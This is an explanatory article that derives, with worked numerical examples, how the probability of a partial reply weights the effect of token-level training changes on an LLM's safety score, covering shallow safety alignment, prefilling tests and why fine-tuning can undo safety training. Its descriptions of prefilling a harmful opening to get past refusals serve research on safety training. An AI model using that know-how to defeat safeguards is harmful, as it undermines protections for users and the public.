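# How the probability of a partial reply weights the effect of a token-level change on the safety of the whole reply

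## How a language model writes a reply and how its safety is scored

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes a reply one small piece of text at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next piece, then draws one according to those probabilities. Developers train the model to refuse harmful requests by changing these probabilities. A change at one point in a reply matters only if the model reaches that point, so its effect on the safety of finished replies depends on how probable the preceding words are. Researchers have used this to explain why safety training seems to alter mainly the first few words of a reply, but they disagree about what it implies for how training should be designed.

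### Tokens and the tree of possible replies

A language model writes a reply in tokens, each a word or part of a word. A common word usually has its own token, which includes the space before it. The probability of each next token depends on the exact tokens already in place. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. GPT-2 splits "Hello, worl" into four tokens, the last of which is "l". After "In the kingdom of the blind, the", it gives the token for "one" a probability of 0.98, and repeatedly choosing the most probable token completes the proverb correctly. Adding a space to the end of the prompt lowers the probability of "one" to five in ten million, and the same procedure no longer produces the proverb.

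The prefix is the part of the reply already written when the model generates the next token. It is empty at the first step. All possible replies can be pictured as a tree in which the trunk is the prompt, each fork is a prefix, and each branch from a fork is a token that could come next. A special end-of-text token ends a reply. Writing a reply means following one path from the trunk to a tip.

The prefix probability is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in a prefix, each given the tokens before it. If a model begins with "I" with probability 0.9, follows "I" with "cannot" with probability 0.8, and follows "I cannot" with "help" with probability 0.5, then the prefix "I cannot help" has probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. Vieira and colleagues define the prefix probability equivalently as the total probability of all complete replies that begin with that prefix.

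The product of the token probabilities shrinks quickly as a reply gets longer. A reply of 325 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of roughly one in a quadrillion. Any particular long reply is therefore very improbable. A kind of reply, such as a refusal, can still be nearly certain because many different replies are refusals.

*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) hypothesizes that replacing one likely token with another usually changes only the surface of the text, but that at some individual tokens it sends the rest of the text in a different direction, as when a story gets the word "hotel" instead of "spaceship". For safety, the obvious candidate is the choice between starting to refuse and starting to comply.

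In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and reward, the prefix is called a "state", the next token an "action" and the whole reply a "trajectory". Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, a survey of training methods, use these terms to distinguish which prefixes the model tends to reach from what it tends to write once it has reached them. The two are linked because each token drawn becomes part of the next prefix, so a small change in the token probabilities at one prefix can change how often the model reaches all the prefixes that extend it.

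### The safety score

To put a number on a model's safety one has to say which replies count as safe. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, do this by supposing a fixed set of acceptable pairs, each pair being a prompt and a complete reply to it. The safety score *S* is the probability that a reply drawn from the model belongs to the set, averaged over prompts:

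*S* = average over prompts *x* of Σ *P*(*y* | *x*), where the sum runs over every reply *y* that is safe for *x*.

Huang and colleagues call this the alignment score, because the same definition applies to qualities other than safety. In one of their experiments, the acceptable replies are positive film reviews.

The tree has far too many tips for anyone to compute the sum, so researchers estimate it. They draw replies from the model, have a judge (usually another language model) label each one as safe or unsafe, and take the share labeled safe. Huang and colleagues drew replies to 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, and used ShieldGemma-9B, a content-moderation model from Google, as the judge. They gave it a list of policies, including ones on hate speech and dangerous content, and asked whether the reply broke any of them. A reply passed only if the judge's answer began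 with "No". In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to judge replies to 330 harmful instructions from eleven categories of misuse. They report the share of harmful replies, which is one minus the safety score.

Such an estimate can be off because the sample is small or because the judge is wrong. Sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of replies. For a model whose true score is 90%, the standard error is about one percentage point with 1,000 replies and about four and a half with 44, the number of prompts Huang and colleagues had for one of their other tasks. Drawing more replies does not reduce judge error, which Huang and colleagues take to be small for the judges they used.

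A model that refused everything would score 100%, because refusing an innocent question breaks no policy. The score also weights each branch of the tree by how often the model takes it. If a model starts on a harmful answer once in 10,000 replies, a test of 1,000 replies has about a 90% chance of containing no such case, and we then can't learn from the estimate how the model behaves after such a start.

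Future safety is the probability that the finished reply will be safe, given the prefix so far and the next token. Suppose a model opens its reply to a harmful request with a refusal 98% of the time, and future safety is then 0.999. The other 2% of the time it begins to comply, and future safety is 0.30. The safety score on this request is 0.98 × 0.999 + 0.02 × 0.30, or about 0.985. The model is mostly safe on this request, even though 70% of the replies that begin to comply end up unsafe.

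### Three ways of training

Developers first train a model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The resulting base model can continue a document but does not reliably answer questions or decline them. Further training turns it into an assistant. Qi and colleagues write that the safety part of this training usually combines supervised fine-tuning with a method that learns from preferences. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how each of these techniques works.

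In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on prompts paired with replies written by people or other models. At each position in a reply, training raises the probability of the token that appears there, given the earlier tokens as the prefix. Because the model does not write these prefixes itself, it can be trained on ones it would almost never produce.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people first compare replies and mark the better one. Developers use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to score the quality of any reply. The language model then writes its own replies, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the tokens of well-scored replies more probable. Lambert contrasts this method, in which the feedback concerns the whole response, with the per-token update of supervised fine-tuning.

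Direct preference optimization (DPO) also uses comparisons, but it needs no reward model. It trains the model directly on pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected, and widens the gap between their probabilities, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. This often lowers the probability of both replies, but lowers that of the rejected one more. In the usual form, the pairs exist before training starts, so DPO learns from given texts. Lambert also describes online variants, which draw fresh replies from the current model during training. Even the usual form can use the model's own replies, because some developers include replies from the model they are about to train in the pairs.

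Zhao and colleagues treat the difference between training on given texts (off-policy) and training on the model's own replies (on-policy) as the most basic one between training methods. This difference determines which prefixes appear in training, because a given text can begin in any way, while the model's own replies begin in ways that are already probable under the model.

### KL divergence and prefilling

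To say how far training has moved a model, researchers need a measure of distance between two sets of next-token probabilities. The standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. For distributions *P* and *Q* over the same tokens it is

*D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*i*) log( *P*(*i*) / *Q*(*i*) ),

summed over the tokens *i*. It is zero when the two agree and grows as *P* puts weight where *Q* puts little. (It is not a distance in the strict sense, since swapping *P* and *Q* changes the value.) Take a position with only two possible tokens. If the trained model gives the first of them 0.9 where the base model gave it 0.1, the divergence is about 1.76, using natural logarithms. If the base model already gave it 0.85, the divergence is about 0.01.

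KL divergence has two uses here. In RLHF, it serves as a penalty that keeps the trained model close to its starting point, so that training for reward does not badly damage its other abilities. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, formulates safety training this way, as minimizing the sum of the divergence from the base model and the expected harm multiplied by a constant that sets how much harm matters. The divergence between a trained model and its base model can also be computed at each position in a reply to show where training changed the model. The result may depend on which prefixes are used. Young's theory averages over prefixes that the trained model itself writes, while Qi and colleagues, in comparing safety-trained models with their base models, measured the divergence along harmful answers from another source.

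Prefilling means starting the model's reply with words it did not choose, so that it must continue from them. It can place the model at any fork in the tree, however unlikely the model was to reach that fork by itself. Anyone who runs an openly available model on their own computer can do this, and Qi and colleagues noted in 2024 that Anthropic offered it to Claude users as a way to steer replies. Researchers use prefilling as a test. They supply the first few tokens of a harmful answer, let the model write the rest, and count how often the result is harmful. Recovery means that the model returns to a safe reply despite the harmful beginning. The test measures future safety after low-probability prefixes, which an ordinary safety score is likely to miss.

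### Whole replies and single tokens

A judge labels a reply only once it is complete, but training can adjust only next-token probabilities, and each set of these belongs to one prefix. This is true even in RLHF, where the reward is for the whole reply, because the reward can affect the model only by changing the probabilities of particular tokens after particular prefixes. One training step changes the probabilities at a great many prefixes together, since the same parameters produce all of them, but we can still ask how much the change at each prefix contributed to the score. Huang and colleagues frame this as a problem of assigning credit for a global result to positions within a sequence.

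Qi and colleagues partly answered this question in June 2024, in a few sentences trying to explain shallow safety alignment, their term for safety training that changes mainly the probabilities of the first few tokens of a reply. They gave a reason for each main style of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates examples, and people do not naturally write examples that start out harmful and then refuse. In RLHF, the reward is based on the model's own replies. Once the model has learned to open with a refusal every time, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is hardly ever penalized for what would follow one.

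Only the RLHF part of the explanation is about prefix probability. The supervised part rests on a habit of human writers, which developers could change by writing different examples. In the invented RLHF case above, 98 of every 100 sampled replies open with a refusal, and the reward on those gives no direct guidance about how to continue the other two. As the model learns to refuse more often, fewer sampled replies provide that guidance, and it disappears as refusals approach 100 in 100. Such a high refusal rate is plausible, since Llama-2-7B-Chat, one of the models that Qi and colleagues tested, opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the harmful instructions. Qi and colleagues offered both parts as a high-level account of why training might turn out shallow, and they did not put it into mathematics.

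In March 2026, Young addressed a related question by working out how strongly training to reduce harm acts at each position in a reply. That strength depends on where the reply's harmfulness is determined, which is not the same as how probable the prefix is. In May 2026, Huang, Chen and Dong stated a lemma that each small token-level change counts towards the safety score in proportion to the probability of the prefix where it applies. They needed the lemma for their main question, which was why later fine-tuning so easily undoes earlier safety training.

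## The derivation: how much one token-level change moves the safety of the whole reply

To prove their lemma, Huang and colleagues need only the definition of the safety score and the product rule from calculus. An invented model with two choices to make is enough to check each step. Asked one particular harmful question, it opens with a refusal 95% of the time, and 99% of the replies that open this way are safe. The other 5% of the time it opens by complying. It then either continues harmfully, with probability 0.9, or turns back and refuses, with probability 0.1. Every reply that continues harmfully is unsafe, and every reply that turns back is safe. To keep things simple, each choice is a single token. The model's safety score on this question is

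0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.9455.

Training could make this model safer at either fork. Moving 0.04 of probability from the complying opening to the refusing one raises the score to 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.9811, a gain of 0.0356. Moving 0.04 from continuing to turning back after a complying opening, with the opening probabilities unchanged, raises the score to 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.14 = 0.9475, a gain of 0.002. The same shift in probability raises the score almost eighteen times as much at the opening.

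### From whole replies to single tokens

For a fixed prompt, write *h* for a prefix, *P*(*h*) for its prefix probability, and *P*(*i* | *h*) for the probability that the model writes token *i* next. A reply made of the tokens *a*, *b* and *c* has probability

*P*(*a*) × *P*(*b* | *a*) × *P*(*c* | *ab*),

and the safety score on this prompt is the sum of such products over all the safe replies. Real replies differ in length, which would make the sums untidy. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *EPIC*, a paper on reinforcement learning for language models, get round this by padding every finished reply with end-of-text tokens up to a fixed length. The padding earns no reward, so it leaves the score as it was.

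Now let training change the next-token probabilities a little at every prefix. Write Δ(*i* | *h*) for the change in the probability of token *i* after prefix *h*. By the product rule, the change in a product is approximately a sum with one term for each factor. In each term one factor gives way to its change and the others stay as they were. For the three-token reply the sum is

Δ(*a*) × *P*(*b* | *a*) × *P*(*c* | *ab*)
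+ *P*(*a*) × Δ(*b* | *a*) × *P*(*c* | *ab*)
+ *P*(*a*) × *P*(*b* | *a*) × Δ(*c* | *ab*).

This is a first-order approximation, so it leaves out every term that multiplies two or more changes together. If all the changes are small, those terms are much smaller still.

Every term in the sum has the same build. Some probabilities come before the changed token, then comes the change, and then the probabilities of whatever follows. The ones before it multiply to the prefix probability. The ones after it need one more step, because the score adds up a great many safe replies, and many of these share both the prefix and the changed token and differ only in how they end. We can collect all of their terms and take out the two common factors, *P*(*h*) and Δ(*i* | *h*). What remains is the total probability of all the safe endings, given the prefix and the token. That is future safety, here written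 *F*(*h*, *i*). The change in the safety score is therefore

Δ*S* ≈ Σ *P*(*h*) × Σ *F*(*h*, *i*) × Δ(*i* | *h*),

where the outer sum runs over prefixes of every length and the inner sum over all tokens *i*. Averaged over prompts, this is Lemma 2.4 of Huang and colleagues.

At the first fork of the example, the prefix is empty, so its probability is 1. Future safety is 0.99 after the refusing opening and 0.1 after the complying one. By the lemma, the gain in safety is 0.99 × 0.04 − 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.0356. At the later fork, the prefix is the complying opening, which has probability 0.05. The gain there is 0.05 × (1 × 0.04 − 0 × 0.04) = 0.002.

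Although the lemma is an approximation, both figures match the direct calculation exactly, as they would for any change at a single fork. The probabilities at one fork enter the product for a given reply at most once, so the score is linear in them and the lemma omits no second-order terms. The lemma can be inexact only when training changes two forks on the same path, but in practice training nearly always does this.

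Huang and colleagues say the contribution of a change is "gated" by the prefix probability. They add that earlier tokens typically have larger prefix probabilities, and connect this with shallow safety alignment. The comparison is sound between a prefix and a longer one that continues it. But it does not show how much each position matters across all prefixes, because later positions have far more possible prefixes, and the prefix probabilities at every position add up to one.

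Averaging over prompts weights the effect in the same way. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows this explicitly by multiplying the probability of the prompt by the probabilities of the tokens. If the question in the example made up 1% of the prompts, both gains would be a hundred times smaller in the overall score. A developer who measures safety on a set of harmful requests therefore determines some of the weights by choosing the requests.

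### Only differences in future safety count

The probabilities at each fork add up to one both before and after training, so their changes add up to zero. Adding the same number to the future safety of every token at a fork therefore leaves the result unchanged. At the opening, the future safeties are 0.99 and 0.1, so the gain is 0.04 times the gap of 0.89, and it would be the same if they were 0.89 and 0.

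A fork where every token has the same future safety therefore contributes nothing, however often the model reaches it. This is probably nearly true of a choice between two phrasings of the same refusal, and of any choice the model makes after it has written the harmful part of an answer. The effect also depends on which tokens lose probability. If the extra 0.04 for the refusing opening had come from another opening that was also 99% safe, the score would not have changed.

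In the example, the gap is 1 at the later fork, where the choice completely determines the outcome, and 0.89 at the opening. The later change has a much smaller effect on the safety of the whole reply only because the model rarely reaches that fork.

A later fork can matter more than the opening in a model that recovers well. Suppose the model turned back after 95% of its complying openings instead of 10%. The gap at the opening would shrink to 0.99 − 0.95 = 0.04, while the later fork would keep its prefix probability of 0.05 and its gap of 1. A small shift of probability would then change the safety of the whole reply slightly more at the later fork. This is possible because the lemma multiplies prefix probability by the gap in future safety, and the gap can grow along a path even though prefix probability never rises.

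Measuring each token against the average at its fork is often convenient. Let *V*(*h*) be the probability of a safe ending from prefix *h*, averaged over the next token. In reinforcement learning, the difference *F*(*h*, *i*) − *V*(*h*) is called the advantage of token *i*. At the opening, *V* is the safety score itself, 0.9455, so the refusing opening has an advantage of 0.0445 and the complying opening has an advantage of −0.8455. Moving 0.04 of probability from the complying opening to the refusing one raises the safety score by 0.04 × 0.0445 + 0.04 × 0.8455 = 0.0356, as before. Refusing is only slightly safer than this model's average because the model nearly always refuses.

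### The policy gradient theorem

The lemma is a special case of a standard result in reinforcement learning, the policy gradient theorem. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved it for any system that moves from state to state by choosing actions. In their notation it reads

∂*ρ*/∂*θ* = Σ *d*(*s*) × Σ (∂*π*(*s*, *a*)/∂*θ*) × *Q*(*s*, *a*),

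with the outer sum over states *s* and the inner sum over actions *a*. Here *ρ* is the system's performance, *θ* stands for its adjustable parameters, and *π*(*s*, *a*) is the probability of action *a* in state *s*. The weight *d*(*s*) measures how often the system visits the state, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the reward to expect after taking the action there.

To get from this to the lemma, we again treat prefixes as states and tokens as actions, and give each finished reply a reward of 1 if it is safe and 0 if it is not. Performance is then the safety score, *d* is the prefix probability and *Q* is future safety. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, a survey of training methods, set out the same correspondence for rewards in general and find it exact. Writing a token adds it to the prefix deterministically, and later rewards need no discounting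 because every reply ends. Text is simpler than the general case in that only one sequence of tokens leads to any given prefix, so *d* is a product of probabilities. A robot, by contrast, may return to the same state by many routes.

Sutton and colleagues point out that the formula contains no term for the effect of the change on how often the system visits each state. A model that refuses more often at the opening reaches every complying prefix less often, but this needs no separate term. The future safety of the complying opening already includes everything that happens after it, so when probability moves away from that opening, the lemma subtracts all of those consequences at once.

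Their proof reaches the same result in a different way. The chance of a safe ending from a prefix changes because the token probabilities at that prefix change and because the chances of a safe ending from each prefix one token longer change. Those chances change for the same two reasons. Repeating this expansion to the end of the reply leaves one contribution for each prefix, multiplied by the probability of reaching that prefix from the start.

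Sutton and colleagues also showed that adding any function of the state to *Q* leaves the gradient unchanged, because the changes in probability at each state sum to zero. This lets us measure *Q* against *V*(*h*). They note that the choice of function can greatly affect how noisy a sampled estimate is, so it matters in practice. They credited earlier authors with versions of the formula from the 1990s.

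The theorem gives the effect of any small change in the action probabilities on performance, whether or not reinforcement learning produced the change. Huang and colleagues could therefore apply the same formula to supervised fine-tuning.

### The same result in logits

At each prefix, a model computes a number called a logit for every token, then turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Training changes the logits, and equal changes in logits can produce very unequal changes in probability. If a token has probability *p*, raising its logit by a small amount raises its probability by about *p*(1 − *p*) times that amount, so the probability hardly changes when *p* is close to 0 or 1.

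Theorem 2.7 of Huang and colleagues restates the lemma in these terms. When one logit rises, the other tokens at the fork lose probability in proportion to what they have. Putting this into the lemma, the effect on the score of raising the logit of token *i* by one small unit is

*P*(*h*) × *P*(*i* | *h*) × (*F*(*h*, *i*) − *V*(*h*)),

which is the prefix probability times the token's own probability times its advantage. Huang and colleagues then rewrite the last two factors with Bayes' rule. Of all the replies that pass through *h*, a share *V*(*h*) end safely. Among those safe replies, let *P*(*i* | *h*, safe) be the fraction that continue with token *i*, and define *P*(*i* | *h*, unsafe) in the same way for the unsafe ones. The share of replies that both take token *i* and end safely is *P*(*i* | *h*) × *F*(*h*, *i*), and it is also *V*(*h*) × *P*(*i* | *h*, safe). A line of algebra then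 gives

Δ*S* ≈ Σ *P*(*h*) × *V*(*h*)(1 − *V*(*h*)) × Σ (*P*(*i* | *h*, safe) − *P*(*i* | *h*, unsafe)) × Δ*z*(*i* | *h*),

where Δ*z* is the change in the logit and the average over prompts is again left out.

The extra factor, *V*(1 − *V*), is the chance of a safe ending times the chance of an unsafe one. Huang and colleagues call it the alignment uncertainty factor. It reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the two endings are equally likely, and falls to zero when the prefix makes either one certain. The bracket after it compares the next-token distributions of safe and unsafe replies at this point. If the two distributions are the same, the bracket is zero and no change to the logits here has a first-order effect.

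In the example, the uncertainty factor at the opening is 0.9455 × 0.0545, or about 0.052. About 99.5% of the safe replies open with a refusal, against 17.4% of the unsafe ones, a difference of 0.82. The product is 0.042 per unit of logit. After a complying opening, the uncertainty factor is higher, at 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the difference is 1, because all of the safe replies turn back and none of the unsafe ones do. Multiplied by the prefix probability of 0.05, this comes to 0.0045. A small push on the logits therefore changes the safety of the whole reply about nine times as much at the opening as it does after a complying opening, compared with eighteen times when the change is measured in probabilities.

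The gap between the two comparisons grows as the model gets safer. If the probability of the refusing opening rises to 99.9% and everything else stays the same, a given shift in probability affects the reply's safety 890 times as much at the opening as at the later fork. For equal small shifts in the logits, the ratio is only about ten. The later fork has less effect in both cases because the model rarely reaches it. With logit shifts, the opening's effect also shrinks, at almost the same rate, because there is hardly any complying probability left to move.

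Treating a shift of 0.04 at each fork as the same amount of training is therefore a little misleading. Going from 0.95 to 0.99 multiplies the odds of refusing by 5.2. Multiplying the odds of turning back by 5.2 would raise that probability from 0.1 to about 0.37, for a gain of 0.013 instead of the 0.002 from a shift of 0.04. The gain from the change at the opening is still larger, at 0.0356, but less than three times as large. Which comparison is fairer depends on how far a particular training method moves the logits at each prefix, which is an input to the lemma.

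### When the changes are large

The lemma assumes small changes, but safety training can make large ones. Suppose the early change of 0.04 is combined with a late change of 0.8, so that the model now turns back after 90% of its complying openings. The lemma gives a gain of 0.0356 for the early change and 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 for the late one. Together they would raise the score by 0.0756 to 1.0211, which is impossible for a probability. The true score is 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.9891, a gain of 0.0436.

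The missing piece is the product of the two changes. If *r* is the probability of the refusing opening and *t* the probability of turning back, the score is 0.99*r* + (1 − *r*)*t*. The exact change in the score is

0.89 × Δ*r* + 0.05 × Δ*t* − Δ*r* × Δ*t*.

The lemma overshoots by exactly the size of the last term, −0.04 × 0.8 = −0.032. If both changes were a tenth of the size, the lemma would give 0.00756 and the true gain would be 0.00724, an error of about 4%.

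The same problem arises in reinforcement learning, where engineers often train a model on replies that a slightly older version of it wrote. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, look at the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one. The ratio for a whole reply is the product of these token ratios, but the usual training objective in effect approximates the product with a sum of the separate changes. In the example, the opening of the reply that complies and then turns back becomes a fifth as likely, and its second token becomes nine times as likely. The whole reply therefore becomes 1.8 times as likely, and its probability rises from 0.005 to 0.009. Adding the changes separately (1 − 0.8 + 8) gives a factor of 8.2 and a probability of 0.041. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the approximation holds only while the two versions of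 the model are close.

This condition is harder to satisfy for long replies because small changes to each token's probability multiply. If each token of a 1,000-token reply became 1% more likely, the whole reply would become about 21,000 times as likely. Adding the separate changes would give a factor of only 11.

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, help explain where the error comes from. They consider a new policy (the rule by which a system picks its actions) that follows the old policy at most steps but departs from it with a small probability α at each one. Until the first departure, the system behaves as it did under the old policy, so the old state probabilities are the right weights for that departure and can be wrong only for later ones. The chance of two departures in the same short run is roughly proportional to α², so the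 error is too.

### The exact formula

A formula that holds for changes of any size needs only one alteration to the lemma. The prefix probabilities have to come from the new model:

*S*(new) − *S*(old) = Σ *P*(new)(*h*) × Σ *F*(old)(*h*, *i*) × Δ(*i* | *h*).

Future safety is still calculated under the old model. In the example, the new model writes the complying opening with probability 0.01 instead of 0.05. The early change contributes 0.0356 as before, and the late one contributes 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008. The total, 0.0436, is the true gain.

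This is Kakade and Langford's performance difference lemma without the discounting of later rewards. Li and colleagues derive the version for language models. The short proof uses a running estimate of a single reply's safety, which is the old model's chance of reaching a safe ending from the current prefix. Each token changes the estimate by that token's advantage, and once the reply is complete, the estimate is 1 if the reply is safe and 0 if it isn't. In the example, the estimate starts at 0.9455. If the reply complies and then turns back, the estimate falls by 0.8455 and then rises by 0.9, ending at 1. For any reply, then, the advantages add up to the outcome minus the old safety score.

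When the new model writes the replies, the average outcome is the new safety score, so the sum of advantages averages to the new score minus the old one. Each prefix enters this average as often as the new model reaches it. At each prefix, the old model's advantages average to zero under the old model's token probabilities, so only the change in those probabilities contributes. This gives the exact formula.

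Li and colleagues use it with replies from the old model, so they need not draw any from the new one. They multiply each token's advantage by the ratio of the new to the old probability of the reply up to and including that token. For the complying opening alone, the ratio is 0.01/0.05, or one fifth.

The change in safety can also be calculated with prefix probabilities from the old model and future safety from the new one. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains an equivalent expression. The new model's future safety after a complying opening is 0.9, so the early change contributes only 0.04 × (0.99 − 0.9) = 0.0036, while the late one contributes 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04. The total is again 0.0436.

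| Prefix probabilities from | Future safety from | Early change | Late change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | Old model (Lemma 2.4) | 0.0356 | 0.0400 | 0.0756 |
| New model | Old model | 0.0356 | 0.0080 | 0.0436 |
| Old model | New model | 0.0036 | 0.0400 | 0.0436 |

The two exact versions give the same total gain but divide it differently between the changes. The early change accounts for more than four fifths of the gain in one version and less than a tenth in the other. For large changes, then, how much of a model's safety comes from its opening tokens depends on the point of comparison.

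### How one fix lowers the value of another

The exact versions correspond to making the changes in different orders. Fixing the opening first raises the safety of the whole reply by 0.0356, and fixing the later fork afterwards adds 0.008. Fixing the later fork in the unchanged model would have added 0.04, five times as much, because the unchanged model reaches that fork five times as often.

Fixing the later fork first also reduces the benefit of fixing the opening. Fixing the later fork adds 0.04 to safety, and fixing the opening afterwards adds 0.0036, about a tenth of what it would have added if done first. A complying opening does little damage once the model nearly always turns back from it. The two fixes partly substitute for each other because both guard against the same bad replies.

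In practice, a method that follows the gradient will probably improve the opening first, because it starts with the weights of the unchanged model, which favor the opening. Every improvement there reduces the weight of what comes after. Kakade and Langford simulated something similar in a system with only two states. At the start, the system spent 80% of its time in the first state and 20% in the second. As it learned to do better in the first state, it stayed there more and had fewer chances to learn in the second. Its share of time in the second state fell as low as one in ten million, and its average reward plateaued for a long time.

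They saw this as the fundamental problem with gradient methods. They wrote that the performance measure is "insensitive to policy improvement at unlikely states", although such improvement may be necessary to get close to the best possible performance. The gain from a small change depends on the states that the current policy visits, but the distance to the best policy depends on the states that the best policy would visit, and these may be quite different. Their remedy was to let the trainer choose the starting states, so that unlikely states also get some weight. For a language model, this would mean starting some replies from prefixes that the model would rarely write.

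It is less clear how much neglecting unlikely prefixes matters when the aim is a high safety score. After the early fix, the example model already scores 0.9811, and perfect recovery at the later fork could add only 0.009. That limit holds as long as the model writes its own openings. If a user prefills a complying opening, that opening has probability 1, so the early fix has no effect, while the late fix raises the chance of a safe reply from 0.1 to 0.9.

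## Do early positions carry the most weight?

Within any one reply, early tokens matter most, as Huang and colleagues comment, because a token-level change counts in proportion to the probability of its prefix. But the tenth token follows a different prefix in almost every reply, so to compare the tenth position with the first, we have to add up the weights of all those prefixes.

### One prefix and one position

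Suppose a model chooses between two equally likely tokens at each of its first ten steps. The first position has only the empty prefix, which has probability 1, while the eleventh has 1,024 possible prefixes, each with probability 1/1,024. A change at just one of these prefixes has about a thousandth of the weight of the same change at the first position. If training makes the change at all 1,024, the weights add up to 1, the same as at the first position. They would still add up to 1 if the tokens were not equally likely, because every reply passes through exactly one prefix of each length.

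The sum includes replies that have already ended, which are padded with end-of-text tokens. Changing the padding can't make a reply safer, so the weight that training can use at a late position is the share of replies that have not yet ended. Late positions therefore lose weight only as fast as replies end. If 30% of a model's replies end before token 200, the usable weight at that position is 0.7.

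A remark in Huang and colleagues' paper implies the same thing. Their main theorem on fine-tuning contains the prefix weights from the lemma, and the remark rewrites the weighted sum over prefixes as an average over complete replies sampled from the model. The prefix probability then no longer appears in the formula, because likely prefixes occur more often in the sample. The remaining sum over positions gives each one the same coefficient. One position can outweigh another only if its uncertainty factor is larger, or if training acts more strongly there on the tokens that distinguish safe replies from unsafe ones. Huang and colleagues do not relate the remark to their comment about early tokens, but it removes most of the support for reading that comment as a claim about positions.

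In the two-choice example, a small push on the logits after a complying opening had about a ninth of the effect of the same push at the opening. The second position also includes the choice after a refusing opening, where 1% of replies still turn harmful. If we treat that as a single choice between staying safe and turning harmful, its prefix probability is 0.95 and its uncertainty factor is 0.01 × 0.99, which gives an effect of 0.0094 per unit of logit. Adding the 0.0045 from the complying branch gives 0.0139 for the whole position, against 0.042 for the opening. The opening still has three times the effect. Prefix probability totals 1 at both positions, so the difference comes from how much the opening choice determines whether the reply is safe.

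### What does favor early positions

Training can use the full weight of a late position only by changing the next-token probabilities after most of the prefixes that lead to it. At the first token one change is enough, because every reply to a prompt starts from the same empty prefix. If a developer samples 1,000 replies to one prompt, all 1,000 give information about the first token. By the fiftieth token, most of the replies will probably have different prefixes, and each gives a single observation of what follows a prefix the model may never produce again. If a model stored its probabilities in a table with a separate row for every prefix, training the late rows would be nearly impossible.

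A language model has no such table. It uses the same parameters to compute the probabilities at every prefix, so an update at one prefix also changes the probabilities at others. In the theory of Huang and colleagues, a matrix called the kernel describes how strongly training at one prefix moves the logits at another. If a model learns to stop partway through dangerous instructions however they are worded, the change applies to prefixes that together make up much of the probability at a late position, so its weight is large. If the model learns to stop only after one particular sentence, the weight is tiny because that exact sentence is improbable. The lemma doesn't determine which will happen, and Huang and colleagues consider the kernel intractable to measure in large models.

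Early positions also have an advantage because the kind of reply often becomes clear early. The underlying tendency is for a model to continue a reply the way it began, which Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) call autoregressive consistency in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. They gave two base models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer, and recorded the probability of each next token in the given replies. For both kinds of reply, the probability rose sharply after the first few tokens and then stayed high. Their formal definition requires probabilities close to 1, but the measured values were nearer 0.5. Those values are high for ordinary prose, where many wordings are possible, and Lyu and colleagues present them as evidence for a "soft" version of the property.

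This is only indirect evidence about safety. Each text in the test was either the refusal or the harmful answer from its pair, so the test could not show how often a model would switch from one to the other by itself. A model can give the next word of a refusal a high probability and still have a small chance, spread over the rest of the reply, of producing something harmful. Detecting that chance requires sampling many completions of the same prefix and judging each one.

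### Harm information

Young proposes a measure of how much each position determines the harm of the finished reply. It starts from expected harm, the average harm of the finished reply given what the model has written so far. When a judge labels replies as safe or unsafe, expected harm is one minus the probability that the finished reply is safe. In the example, it is 0.0545 before the model writes anything, then falls to 0.01 after a refusing opening or rises to 0.9 after a complying one.

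The average of those two values, weighted by how often the model opens each way, is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.0545, which is the starting value. At every token, the expected harm beforehand equals the average of its possible values afterward, weighted the same way. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. The usual example is a gambler's money in a fair game, which may rise or fall with each bet but on average stays the same.

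Each token therefore shifts expected harm by some amount, which Young calls the innovation. It is the token's advantage with the sign reversed, so the shifts in one reply add up to its actual harm minus the starting expectation. They are also uncorrelated, because the next shift averages zero whatever has happened before it, and the variances of uncorrelated quantities add. Young defines the harm information at position *t* as the average squared shift there:

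*I*(*t*) = average of (expected harm after token *t* − expected harm before token *t*)².

The sum of this quantity over all positions equals the variance of harm across the model's replies. Each position's share of the sum shows how much of the variation in harm comes from the choice of token there.

In the example, the total variance is 0.0545 × 0.9455, or about 0.0515. The two possible values of expected harm after the opening differ by 0.89, so the harm information there is 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.89², or about 0.0376. At each later fork, the harm information is the probability of reaching the fork times the chances of a safe and an unsafe ending from there.

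| Fork | Probability of reaching it | Harm information | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 1 | 0.0376 | 73% |
| After a complying opening | 0.05 | 0.0045 | 9% |
| After a refusing opening | 0.95 | 0.0094 | 18% |

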